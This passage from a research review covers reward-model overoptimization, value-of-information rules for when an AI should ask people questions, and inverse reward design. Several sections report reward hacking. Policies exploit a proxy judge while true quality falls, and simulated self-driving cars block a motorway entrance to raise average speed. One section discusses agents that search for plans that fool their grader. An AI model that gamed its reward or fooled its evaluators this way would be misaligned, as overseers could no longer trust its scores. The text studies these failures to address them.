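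They then used reinforcement learning to train a summarizer to score highly with one reward model, and checked at intervals how similarly pairs of reward models ranked its summaries. The average correlation between the rankings fell, especially when the summarizer was free to move far from its starting point. Differences appeared even with a mild form of optimization, selecting the best of 16 summaries. Two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different summaries more than half the time.

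*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a more recent case of the same divergence. It trains a policy to get high ratings from one judge while a separate reference judge also rates it. Between training steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 502. The ratings are on different scales, so only the directions of change can be compared. The experiment doesn't show why the ratings diverged, and no people checked whether the answers had become worse.

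When questions have objectively correct answers, we can check which score to believe. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one, a method called *best-of-N*. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% but fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues then lowered the scores of answers unlike those the language model usually writes. With 512 answers, this raised accuracy to 81.1% on the mathematics problems and 11.0% on the reasoning tasks. Much of the drop therefore came from unusual answers that the reward model overrated. On the reasoning tasks, ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most typical answer worked even better, with 22.1% accuracy.

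Optimization doesn't always open such a gap. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run of 100 training steps in which the reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy of the policy's answers, even though the policy was changing. But the optimization in this run may have been weak, because 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training were all right or all wrong, and such groups gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

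Disagreement helps an agent only if it tends to accompany error. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* with five preference models and a language model that stood in for human judges. The five models' average prediction was right 92.0% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where they disagreed least, but 59.4% of the time, not much better than chance, on the tenth where they disagreed most.

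But the models can also agree and be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found that all the reward models in an ensemble could give a high score to the same long-winded reply that didn't answer the question. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that the models' scores alone can't reveal an error that all of them share. They also showed that, apart from any fixed offset, the top-scoring of *K* answers is overrated on average by at most √(2*v* log *K*), where *v* measures the spread of the models' averaged error. If each model's error has variance 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, then for 1,000 answers this bound is 3.7 with one model and 2.9 with five. Even with infinitely many models it would be 2.6, because averaging removes only the errors they don't share.

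### Turner's objection

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objects that searching for whatever a grader scores highest is a design choice. An agent built this way has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, and a more capable agent will find more of them. Turner compares a child who wants to do whatever its mother would rate as hard work with a child who wants to work hard. Only the first has anything to gain from studying the mother's blind spots. On this view, engineers should aim for agents that resemble the second child and don't search every possible plan for the highest rating. A person who compares only three research projects may overrate one of them, but the mistake will rarely be a disaster.

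The usual reply is that gentler methods still select for errors. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, an agent that improves its plan in small steps is still, in effect, searching a space of plans, and if its estimate of value is imperfect, it moves toward plans whose value it overestimates. *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* argues that mild optimization reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it.

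Turner is right that the amount of search matters a great deal. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, best-of-*n* can only return an answer that the original model could write, and its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model writes one. If the model does so once in a million answers, a search through 512 answers has about a 0.05% chance of including it, and a search through a million has a 63% chance. Reinforcement learning can go further because it can make the model write the exploit more often.

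But a less thorough search doesn't resolve the original ambiguity. The second child also had to learn from examples what hard work is. If those examples fit two ideas of hard work, the child may sincerely pursue the wrong one. Turner's proposal would make an agent less likely to seek out cases where the two ideas conflict, but the agent could still come across them by chance.

### Only the top of the ranking matters

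Optimization also reduces the number of answers an agent needs. A classifier has to label every input it receives, but an optimizer carries out only one option at a time, so it can leave thousands of options unresolved if none of them has a serious chance of being the best.

In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 options are badly measured. Suppose the agent shows a person its top-ranked option before acting, learns the true value, and ranks the options again. On average, only about three of the ten rank above all the ordinary options. After about three questions, the top option will usually be an ordinary one that really is good, so the agent never has to ask about the other seven.

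Engineers can also search for disagreement deliberately, to find where they need more labels. Formenti and colleagues trained one language model to write answers that make their five preference models disagree, and a second to write answers that resist this. The average variance between the five predictions rose from 0.0051 to 0.0139. The share of comparisons with both high disagreement and a wrong average prediction rose from 4.4% to 9.6%, so a person who checked the high-disagreement comparisons would find more errors. The average prediction was wrong more often on the untrained models' answers, 34.3% against 19.4%, but a smaller share of those errors came with high disagreement. The experiment didn't test whether correcting the errors found this way makes the preference models more reliable.

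It can be worth asking about an option with a low average score if its value is uncertain enough. Suppose the third feature in the earlier example had a weight with a mean of −0.1 instead of 0.1. The averaging agent would leave the feature at 0 and never learn its true weight. Yet raising it to 100 would have a 40% chance of gaining more than the 14.1 the agent can get from the other two features together.

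## Asking only when the answer could change the action

In the last example, the agent leaves the third feature at 0 because raising it to 100 would lose 10 on average. If a person could first tell it the feature's exact weight, the agent would raise the feature only when the weight was positive and would gain about 35 on average. The agent should therefore ask only if the burden of asking, measured in the same units, is no greater than that gain.

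Decision theorists call this amount the *value of information*. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (Kamatsuka and Yoshida, 2026) takes the standard definitions of the value of information from Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 book, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*. In a 1966 paper, Ronald Howard asked how much a construction company should pay to learn the lowest rival bid for a contract. If it knew that bid, the company could bid just below it, or stay out if the rival's price wouldn't cover the company's own costs.

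### Perfect and imperfect answers

Let P(*h*) be the plausibility of hypothesis *h*, and let *U*(*a*, *h*) be the value of action *a* if *h* is true. A system that doesn't ask should take the action with the highest average value. A system that learns the truth first can take the best action for whichever hypothesis is true. The *value of perfect information* is the difference between the two averages:

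VPI = Σₕ P(*h*) maxₐ *U*(*a*, *h*) − maxₐ Σₕ P(*h*) *U*(*a*, *h*).

This is also the expected regret of the action the system would take without asking.

Most answers reveal only part of the truth. If *y* is a possible answer to a query *q*, hearing it changes the plausibilities from P(*h*) to P(*h* | *y*). The value of the query is

VOI(*q*) = Σ_y P(*y*) maxₐ Σₕ P(*h* | *y*) *U*(*a*, *h*) − maxₐ Σₕ P(*h*) *U*(*a*, *h*).

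If the system's probabilities are right, the expected value of an answer is never negative, because the system can always ignore the answer. It is also never more than the value of perfect information. A system can therefore first check whether knowing the whole truth would be worth the burden of a question. If it wouldn't, no single question is worth asking.

*An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) states the resulting rule for asking. It applies the rule to medical expert systems such as Pathfinder, which helped pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. The system recommends a test if and only if the test's value exceeds its cost. If several tests qualify, it recommends the one whose value exceeds its cost by the most.

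*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from public health. A simple model predicts that halving air pollution from transport would prevent about 375 strokes a year, but the true number could plausibly be from 120 to 800. Suppose a government will adopt the policy only if it prevents more than 500. On current evidence, the government would reject it. Learning that the true number is 200 would have no value because the government would still reject the policy. If it learned that the number is 700, it would adopt the policy, and the gain would be the 200 prevented strokes above the 500 threshold.

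An answer also has to contain something the system couldn't work out for itself. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation computed from a model's inputs and prediction adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. People aren't ideal decision-makers, so an explanation may still help them.

### Three hypotheses and two actions

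Suppose a delivery robot can cross a garden or go round by the road. It has three hypotheses about what people want, with plausibilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Crossing the garden is worth 10, 4 and 6 under these hypotheses, and taking the road is worth 3, 1 and 5. The hypotheses disagree about the value of both actions, so a robot following the most cautious rule would ask. But crossing the garden is best under all three, so the answer wouldn't change what the robot does, and the value of asking is zero.

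Now suppose people care about a flower bed under the third hypothesis, and the robot would crush it, so crossing the garden is worth −50. On average, crossing is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 50 = −3.8, while the road is worth 2.8. Without asking, the robot takes the road. If it knew which hypothesis was true, it would cross under the first two and take the road under the third, for an average of 5 + 1.2 + 1 = 7.2. So asking is worth up to 7.2 − 2.8 = 4.4.

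The table also shows what happens when the third hypothesis is less plausible. The other two keep their ratio of five to three.

| Plausibility of third hypothesis | Value of garden under it | Average for garden | Average for road | Average knowing the truth | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 7.4 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −50 | −3.8 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.02 | −50 | 6.595 | 2.305 | 7.695 | 1.1 |
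| 0.001 | −50 | 7.692 | 2.253 | 7.747 | 0.055 |

In the last two rows, the robot would cross the garden without asking. This is a mistake only if the third hypothesis is true, in which case it loses 5 − (−50) = 55. The value of asking is the plausibility of that hypothesis times this loss, which is 0.02 × 55 = 1.1 in the first of these rows and 0.001 × 55 = 0.055 in the second.

The robot switches from the garden to the road when the third hypothesis reaches a plausibility of 1/11, or about 9%. At that point the two actions are equally good on average, and the value of asking peaks at 5. Above that plausibility, the likely mistake is an unnecessary detour, with an average loss of 5.5 if nobody minds about the flower bed. At a plausibility of 0.2, the value of asking is 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4, as before. If each question counts as a loss of 0.1, the robot should ask whenever the plausibility is between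 about 0.2% and 98%.

The same sum works for any number of hypotheses. Each one contributes its plausibility times the regret that the system's default action would cause if that hypothesis were true. Hypotheses under which the default action is best contribute nothing, no matter how many there are or how much they differ in other ways. Asking therefore has value only when there is *decision-relevant ambiguity*, which is uncertainty among hypotheses that favour different actions in the current situation. If the hypotheses that favour another action have a total plausibility of ε and the regret is never more than *S*, the value of asking is at most ε*S*.

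If the system asked only when the answer could change its action, Soares's programmers wouldn't have to answer most of the questions about wind. When wind doesn't affect how good any of the available actions is, the answer can't change what the system does. The answer to a question about brains could determine whether the system helps people or builds dolls, so the system would ask that question first, but only if at least one hypothesis on its list makes brains important.

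The rule also treats rare hypotheses differently from a fixed threshold on plausibility. A threshold of 5% would have the robot ignore the flower bed at 2%, even though asking is worth 1.1. Asking about a hypothesis with a plausibility of one in a billion and stakes of 55 is worth almost nothing, so the robot can safely ignore it. If the stakes were 100 billion, asking would be worth 100. Very large stakes can therefore lead a system to ask about far-fetched hypotheses, whose plausibility it is also likely to misjudge.

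### Why information gain is a different measure

Many active learners choose questions by *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σₕ P(*h*) log₂ P(*h*), in bits. An answer that settles a fair coin toss gives one bit. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) shows that information gain and the value of information are similar in form. Both score the system's beliefs after each possible answer and average the scores over the answers. The score is the negative of the entropy for information gain and the expected value of the best action for the value of information.

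Information gain and value can still rank questions in opposite orders. In the first version of the garden example, learning the true hypothesis gives 1.49 bits but is worth nothing. In the version where the flower-bed hypothesis has a plausibility of 0.02, suppose the robot can ask one of two questions. The answer to "Do you need the parcel today?" is "yes" under the first and third hypotheses and "no" under the second. This question gives 0.95 bits but is worth nothing, because the robot crosses the garden whatever the answer. "Do you mind about the flower bed?" is worth 1.1 but gives only 0.14 bits, because the answer is almost certainly "no", so a robot that maximizes information gain would ask about the parcel instead.

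Stopping at a fixed level of confidence has a similar flaw, because it ignores how much a right answer is worth. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language-model agents, compares guessing an animal, where a right answer is worth 1, with diagnosing a disease, where it is worth 10. An agent that is 90% sure can gain at most 0.1 from another question about the animal and at most 1 from another about the disease. If asking a question subtracts 0.5 from the payoff, only the question about the disease could be worth asking, but a 90% confidence threshold would stop the agent from asking either one.

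Information gain is the right measure for some tasks. Kamatsuka and Yoshida show that it equals the value of information when the action is to report a probability for each possibility and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true one. A weather forecaster scored this way should value every bit of information about the weather. Information gain can also be a sensible substitute when a system doesn't know what decisions it will face, since an answer that doesn't affect its current action may affect a later one.

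If the system has some idea of its future decisions, it can count them instead. Jackson and colleagues multiply the benefit per person by the number of people the decision will affect, now and in future. Likewise, if the robot will make the same delivery 1,000 times and one answer about the flower bed settles them all, that answer is worth 55 even at a plausibility of 0.001. This assumes that the robot wouldn't otherwise find out, for example from a gardener's complaint after the first delivery.

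### What a question costs

A system can weigh the value of asking a question against the time a person spends answering it only if both are in the same units. Health economists have the same problem with money and health. Jackson and colleagues report that NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, values a year of life in good health at around £20,000 to £30,000. Someone has to put a similar value on a person's attention. If a minute is worth 0.1 in the robot's units, a question that takes thirty seconds uses 0.05 worth of attention. The flower-bed question, worth 0.055 at a plausibility of 0.001, is then barely worth asking.

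Dong and colleagues assign each question a fixed penalty for the user's time and effort, but the tenth question of the day is probably more of a burden than the first. Bilgic and Getoor (2014), in *Value of Information Lattice*, let the penalty for each test depend on earlier results. For example, a treadmill test is riskier for a patient found to have high cholesterol. A system could similarly set a higher penalty for interrupting someone who has just answered several questions. Krause and Guestrin also allow a fixed budget instead of a penalty. If a person will answer thirty questions in an afternoon, the system has to compare each question with the others it could ask instead, even if all of them would be useful.

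Waiting for an answer also reduces the value of asking. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* covers chemical testing, where people may stay exposed while a test runs. It therefore calculates the value of perfect information that arrives immediately, and treats the duration of a real test separately. In the garden example with a plausibility of 0.02, acting at once is worth 6.595 and acting on the truth is worth 7.695. The robot should therefore cross the garden without asking if every outcome loses more than about a seventh of its value during the wait for a reply. The loss is smaller if the robot can do other useful work in the meantime.

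The person may also answer wrongly, which lowers the value of the answer rather than adding to the burden of asking. Suppose the robot asks about the flower bed when the plausibility is 0.2, and the person answers wrongly 10% of the time. A correct "no" saves a detour, which gains 0.8 × 0.9 × 5.5 = 3.96 on average. A mistaken "no" sends the robot through the flower bed, which loses 0.2 × 0.1 × 55 = 1.1 on average. The value of asking therefore falls from 4.4 to 2.86.

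If the person answers wrongly more than about 29% of the time, asking has no value. Even after a "no", the probability of the third hypothesis stays above 1/11, so the robot takes the road either way. The answer still gives some information gain, since it makes the hypothesis a little more or less plausible.

Errors reduce the value of asking more when the hypothesis is unlikely to begin with. At a plausibility of 0.02, a 10% error rate lowers the value from 1.1 to 0.45. At 0.001, the value falls to zero because nearly every "yes" is a mistake, so hearing one raises the plausibility only to 0.009 and the robot still crosses the garden.

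### Questions that are worth asking only together

The robot could ask again. If the person's errors are independent, each "yes" multiplies the odds of the third hypothesis by nine. Two in a row raise its plausibility from 0.1% to 7.5%, which is still below 1/11, but a third raises it to 42%, and the robot takes the road. A plan to ask up to three times, stopping at the first "no", is worth about 0.035. It needs only 1.1 questions on average, so it is worthwhile if the burden of each question is less than about 0.03. A robot that evaluates one question at a time would never ask the first, because the answer can't change its action. Asking again wouldn't help if the person misunderstands the question in the same way each time.

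Some questions are useless alone, even when answered correctly. Suppose a system has to decide whether to pack a plug adapter for someone's trip. The laptop's plug and the hotel's sockets are each one of the same two types, and all four combinations are equally likely. The right choice scores 10 and the wrong one 0. Without asking, the system is right half the time, so its expected score is 5. Learning only the plug type or only the socket type leaves the expected score at 5, because the two are still equally likely to match or not. Learning both raises it to 10. If each question subtracts 1 from the score, the system should ask both, but a system that looks only one question ahead asks neither.

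Bilgic and Getoor give an abstract example of this pattern, in which a label depends on whether two features differ. They also give a less extreme table of probabilities, in which misclassifying a case carries a penalty of 50. Their probabilities make the first feature alone worth 1.2, the second alone worth nothing, and both together worth 5.4. In experiments on five medical datasets, they found that looking only one test ahead often made a system less likely to order tests, because it didn't account for the benefit of combining them.

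One-step lookahead works better for measures with *diminishing returns*, where each new observation helps less the more the system already has. Krause and Guestrin cite a result that, for such measures, repeatedly choosing the best next observation achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. They prove that the value of information doesn't always have diminishing returns. A system may need several observations before it has enough evidence to change its action, just as the robot needs three answers.

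It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study by Gorry in which one-step lookahead did not significantly reduce the accuracy of an expert system for congenital heart disease. A better question can also remove the problem. "Will your plug fit the hotel's sockets?" is worth 5 on its own if the traveller knows the answer.

Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation, because thirty yes-or-no questions have about a billion combinations of answers. Heckerman and colleagues propose a shortcut for when no single test is worthwhile. The system ranks the tests by value minus cost, then checks whether the top two together are worth more than they cost, then the top three, and so on. This would find the plug and the socket if they were the only two questions. But if they were hidden at random among 100 questions that all look equally worthless alone,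 the first group to include both would have about 67 questions on average. At a cost of 1 per question, the system would reject that group.

No fast way to calculate the exact value of a question is likely to work in every case. Krause and Guestrin prove that even calculating the value of a given set of observations is intractable in general, in a simple model where the observations are independent once the hypothesis is known. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) proves that computing the largest gain that perfect information could bring in decisions with several steps is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Practical systems therefore approximate the value of a question, often by looking one step ahead and considering only a short list of candidates.

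## Inverse reward design and active questions about reward functions

The value of a question depends on how plausible the system finds each possible goal before asking, and a system that learns what people want has to base this on something people did. Often, an engineer has written a reward function and adjusted it until the agent behaved well in tests. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the agent should treat this function as evidence of what the engineer wants, but only for the environment in which the engineer tested it.

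"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who designs a robot that has to reach a target across grass and dirt. Her reward function favours short routes and penalizes grass. The robot later meets lava, which the function doesn't mention, and drives into it. Alice tested the robot only in places without lava, so a reward function that also penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests. The function she wrote therefore doesn't help determine whether she wants the robot to avoid lava.

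### How likely Alice is to write a given reward function

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the function that Alice writes a *proxy*. They assume that she is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour she truly values in the training environment. Let *w* be the true weights on features such as the amount of grass crossed, and let *v* be the weights in the proxy. Let φ(*v*) be the average feature totals that the agent produces when it follows the proxy in the training environment. Then

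P(*v* | *w*) = exp(β *w*·φ(*v*)) / *Z*(*w*),

where *Z*(*w*) is the sum of exp(β *w*·φ(*v*′)) over every proxy *v*′ that Alice could have written. The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards. If β is 0, she picks a proxy at random, and if it is very large, she almost always picks one of the best. By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of *w* after the agent sees her proxy is proportional to P(*w*) × P(*v* | *w*).

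In the lava example, the robot crosses no lava in training whichever proxy it is given, so the lava entry of φ is always zero. The true weight on lava is multiplied by zero everywhere in the formula, so Alice's proxy leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as before. The formula also covers features that always occurred together. If two sensors agreed about every square in training, Alice's behaviour is equally good evidence for a reward based on either sensor.

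The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because the agent must plan its behaviour under every possible proxy to find *Z*(*w*). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations, including one that treats the proxy as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces.

A robot that is uncertain about lava may still cross it. If the possible weights on lava average zero, a robot that maximizes average reward will treat lava as neutral and cross it whenever that is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw several sets of weights, with more plausible sets drawn more often, and score each square by the lowest reward that any of them gave it. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, the lowest of ten draws is about −8 on average, so the robot goes around the lava.

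"Inverse Reward Design" tested this on grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The proxy was a linear rule fitted to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target squares. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The cautious robot did worse because it was harder to infer the reward from behaviour that depended on the labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers.

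A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids good surprises. For example, it would go around a pot of gold if its training had included no gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to solving this.

### The forgotten night flights

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns reward design into a series of such questions. In its example, Alice wants an assistant that buys flights. She prefers cheap ones, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying at night. Her first reward function counts only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight. She sees that a $7 flight is better because it is non-stop, so she adds a penalty of 5 for each stop. The assistant now correctly picks the $7 flight, and Alice thinks she has finished, but she has forgotten to penalize night flights.

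The following details fit the prices and choices in the example.

| Flight | Stops | Time | Price plus $5 per stop | The same plus $3 for a night flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1 | Night | $11 | $14 |
| $7 | 0 | Night | $7 | $10 |
| $8 | 1 | Day | $13 | $13 |

The $7 flight is best whether or not Alice minds flying at night, so her finished reward function reveals very little about night flights. Comparing the two worse flights reveals more. The assistant offers Alice two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads it to buy the $6 flight and the other the $8 flight. She chooses the second, because $13 is less than $14. Both flights have one stop, so the assistant can infer that avoiding a night flight is probably worth more than $2 to her.

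The likelihood formula gives the size of this effect. Suppose the assistant considers only two hypotheses, that Alice doesn't mind night flights and that she would pay $3 to avoid one, and starts with a probability of 50% on each. Suppose also that β is 1 per dollar and that exactly one proxy leads to each flight. The probability of the $3 hypothesis is then 49% after Alice's finished reward function and 85% after her answer to the question.

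The assistant now chooses between a non-stop night flight for $6 and a non-stop day flight for $8. Before Alice answered the question, the average penalty for flying at night was $1.47, so the assistant would have bought the night flight. After her answer, the average penalty is $2.56, so it buys the day flight, which is the one she wants.

### Choosing the next question

Mindermann and colleagues used two types of query. In a *discrete query*, Alice chooses the best of a few complete reward functions and can look at the behaviour each one produces. Asking about small sets lets the system learn how she ranks the bad options as well as which option is best. If she never made mistakes, a single choice among ten reward functions with different results would have ten possible outcomes, while repeated choices between two could show which of about 3.6 million complete rankings is hers.

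In a *feature query*, the system fixes most of the weights and lets Alice set the rest, perhaps by moving a slider and watching the behaviour change. This may be easier than comparing two reward functions that differ in twenty ways. The fixed weights also determine which behaviours she sees. To calculate how useful a feature query would be, the system considers only a few settings, such as nine values for one free weight or three values for each of three free weights.

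The system picks queries by information gain about the reward function. It does not calculate the value of information. For an answer *a*, it computes the information gain as

H(*a*) − Σₕ P(*h*) H(*a* | *h*),

where H is entropy. The first term measures how unpredictable Alice's answer is. The second subtracts the unpredictability that would remain if the system knew the true reward function, since that comes only from her mistakes. For the question about the two flights, this is 0.98 − 0.68 = 0.30 bits. The figure is the same whether or not the answer could change which flight the assistant buys next.

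The method is still connected to decisions in two ways. Alice's answers depend only on the behaviour that each reward function produces, so a query has no information gain if all its options lead to the same behaviour. Mindermann and colleagues also judged the method by its regret in new environments. But Alice compares only behaviours from the training environment, and the choices that matter later may be different.

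Finding the best query exactly would take too long, because there are about 75 million ways to choose five reward functions from a pool of 100. The system instead starts with one function at random, then repeatedly adds the one that most increases the information gain, which takes a few hundred calculations. For feature queries, it also chooses the free weights greedily, and it adjusts the fixed weights by gradient descent. For discrete queries, it computes the behaviour for every function in the pool beforehand, so it does no planning while Alice waits.

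### Twenty questions to a simulated designer

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on two tasks with 20 features each. In one, the agent chose among 100 flights with random features. In the other, it moved through a 10 × 10 grid containing 20 objects, some of which it should approach and others avoid. The system usually considered a million candidate reward functions. After each of 20 queries, the agent acted in 100 new environments, maximizing the plausibility-weighted average of the remaining candidates, and the researchers measured its average regret.

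One experiment compared small queries with a full-size one, in which the designer picks from every available reward function, as in the original inverse reward design. The experiment limited the candidates to 10,000 to make this feasible. The full-size query did best at first, but after as few as five queries, small random ones led to lower regret. By then the system had mostly learned which behaviour was best in training, and it needed comparisons between worse behaviours.

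Active selection did much better than random selection, and its advantage grew over time, probably because a random question is unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remains. The greedy method did as well as a search through 10,000 random queries. For feature queries, choosing both the free and the fixed weights carefully worked best, though choosing only the free ones carefully also gave good results.

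The questions a designer answers can involve simpler reward functions than the one that describes her preferences. Suppose Alice minds night flights only when they include a stop. No linear reward function can express this, but she can still choose between two linear functions by comparing the flights they lead to, and her choice reflects her actual preferences. Mindermann and colleagues tested this with true reward functions that had hundreds of terms for interactions between features, and the system inferred them well from questions about linear functions alone. When it wrongly assumed that the true function was linear, it became confident but had high regret. This is a failure of realizability, and because the system's uncertainty was low, it would have had no reason to keep asking.

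The other experiments were more favourable than real use would be. The true reward function was always on the system's list. A program supplied the answers, using the same formula and β that the system used to interpret them. The program was no more likely to make mistakes with a long list of options than with a short one. Mindermann and colleagues wanted to run user studies but had not done so.

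They also acknowledged that the method can't learn the weight of a feature absent from the training environment. If that environment has no lava, no reward function in any query leads the robot through lava, so no answer contains information about it. If brains never varied in training, this method would never ask about them, whereas the system that Soares imagined eventually did.

### Showing the designer new environments

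He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, proposed having the system choose the environment as well. Engineers already revise a reward function each time they find a situation where it fails, and the system tries to show them such situations before deployment. It draws candidate environments from a simulator, picks the one with the highest expected information gain, and asks the designer for a reward function that works there. The designer can write a reward function for that environment alone or revise the old one to work in all the environments so far.

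He and Dragan wanted to minimize regret after deployment, but the system can't calculate that regret because it doesn't know where people will use it. They used information gain instead, since a system that knew the true reward function would have no regret in any environment. To save computation, they looked only one environment ahead and assumed that the designer's next answer would be the true reward function.

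They tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among other cars and obstacles. With simulated designers, the method reduced regret faster than choosing environments at random or choosing those with the most crowded roads. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the road was nearly empty, but the current reward function made the car crash into one of the two other vehicles.

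They also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards over four rounds. Nobody knew the true reward function, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as colliding or leaving the road. The environments chosen by information gain led to the fewest violations on average. These environments also exposed problems that the rules missed, such as a car that narrowly avoided a collision.

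This approach can deal with lava if the simulator generates it. The designer may then notice that she needs a new feature and add it, after which the system recalculates its plausibilities from all her earlier reward functions. But if nobody thought to put lava in the simulator, the system can't show it to her. He and Dragan don't guarantee that the approach will find the failures that matter, and they warn that deployment environments very different from the simulated ones could still cause unexpected failures.

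Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, instead used environments that the agent encounters during deployment and collects into batches. For each batch, the system chooses one query, and a person answers it separately for every environment. In the meantime, the agent plans cautiously, for example by subtracting the variance of a reward from its average. The plausibilities of the reward functions carry over to the next batch, which may contain new features.

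In simulations on 12 × 12 grids, the batch method found the true reward function after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. The 10-answer result came from one query answered in ten environments, so counting queries understates the person's work. With a single environment, the earlier method came close to the best performance after about 50 answers but never fully identified the function. When Liampas added new features with each batch, the batch method needed about 40 answers. When Liampas asked for only one answer per batch, the system failed to settle on a reward function.

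Caution had a drawback here too, because the agent sometimes stayed near its starting point and ignored the goal. Liampas calls this problem "blindness to success". It did the least harm when the penalty for variance was mild. As in the earlier experiments, a program gave all the answers.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

These early methods assume that the designer's reward function works fairly well in training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) drops this assumption. In one of its tasks, the reward is the average speed of traffic, and self-driving cars maximize it by blocking a motorway entrance so that no more cars can join.

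Their method learns a correction and adds it to the original reward function. A person judges which of two behaviours is better, one that the agent learned by optimizing the current reward function and one from an existing reference policy. The method leaves the original function unchanged where it ranked the two correctly. Where it ranked them wrongly, the method is biased towards lowering the reward of the worse behaviour, since most harmful errors come from rewarding something too much.

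Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on pandemic policy, insulin dosing, traffic and a small grid task. After two rounds of corrections, the method did better than the alternatives on every task except traffic, where it matched the best of them. But in the insulin task, extended training on the repaired reward function eventually made the results worse. These experiments also used simulated preferences.

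A program can also write the original reward function. *RDA* (2026) describes a system that produces one from an instruction such as text or a video. Applying inverse reward design to such a function would require a model of the program's mistakes, which may not resemble Alice's.

Some evidence now also comes from real users. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines questions about behaviour with the design of new environments. The system samples several plausible reward functions, works out the best behaviour under each, and asks a person to compare two of these behaviours. It also searches for an environment in which the comparison has high information gain, for example by changing a road from grass to gravel.

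In Tung and colleagues' study, 25 people answered six questions for each of two tasks. The median correlation between the learned rewards and the true ones was 0.97 for a robot arm that had to avoid carrying coffee over electronics, and 0.78 for a delivery robot that had to avoid asphalt roads. The better of two other methods reached 0.75 and 0.57. People also found the new method's questions easier to answer. But Tung and colleagues had told them which behaviour to prefer, so the study shows that people can communicate a given preference in six answers. They might need to answer more questions if they also had to work out their own preferences.

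People may also fail to notice the feature that a question is about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee and keeps the coffee away from a laptop but mostly ignores how close it gets to people. The usual method treats all demonstrations as equally informative, so it can produce a confident but wrong estimate of how much a neglected feature matters. It then uses its first questions to correct that mistake.

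Their robot uses an existing method to detect which features the teacher neglected, then resets its beliefs about those features to complete uncertainty while keeping what it learned about the others. Questions with high information gain then tend to be about the neglected features, and the robot tells the person which features to look at. In simulation, resetting the beliefs improved results by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, resetting the beliefs and telling people which features to look at each helped, and combining them helped more.

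The robot also uses a language model to judge which features are irrelevant to the task, and it assumes their weights are close to zero. As a result, it asks fewer questions about things like the fruit on the table. But it could also ignore a feature that matters, just as a strong prior can make a system ignore the difference between a person and a doll.

Even with good questions, no method can learn from environments it never sees. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) puts this limit into a theorem. Its system chooses an environment from a fixed list and observes an expert acting in it, favouring environments where the best behaviour depends strongly on parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The paper calls this quantity "information gain", but unlike the usual measure, it is directly linked to regret. The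 paper proves that regret in an environment is at most this quantity multiplied by a measure of the remaining error.

In a test with 100 mazes, a version of the method needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 spread evenly over the mazes. It often chose mazes that nobody could solve. If the expert can't reach any goal and wanders at random, the system learns that all the reachable squares are equally good. The tests and theorems cover only small environments with linear rewards.

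For a new environment outside the list, Villin and colleagues bound the regret by two terms. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

*D*/*N* + *gB*²,

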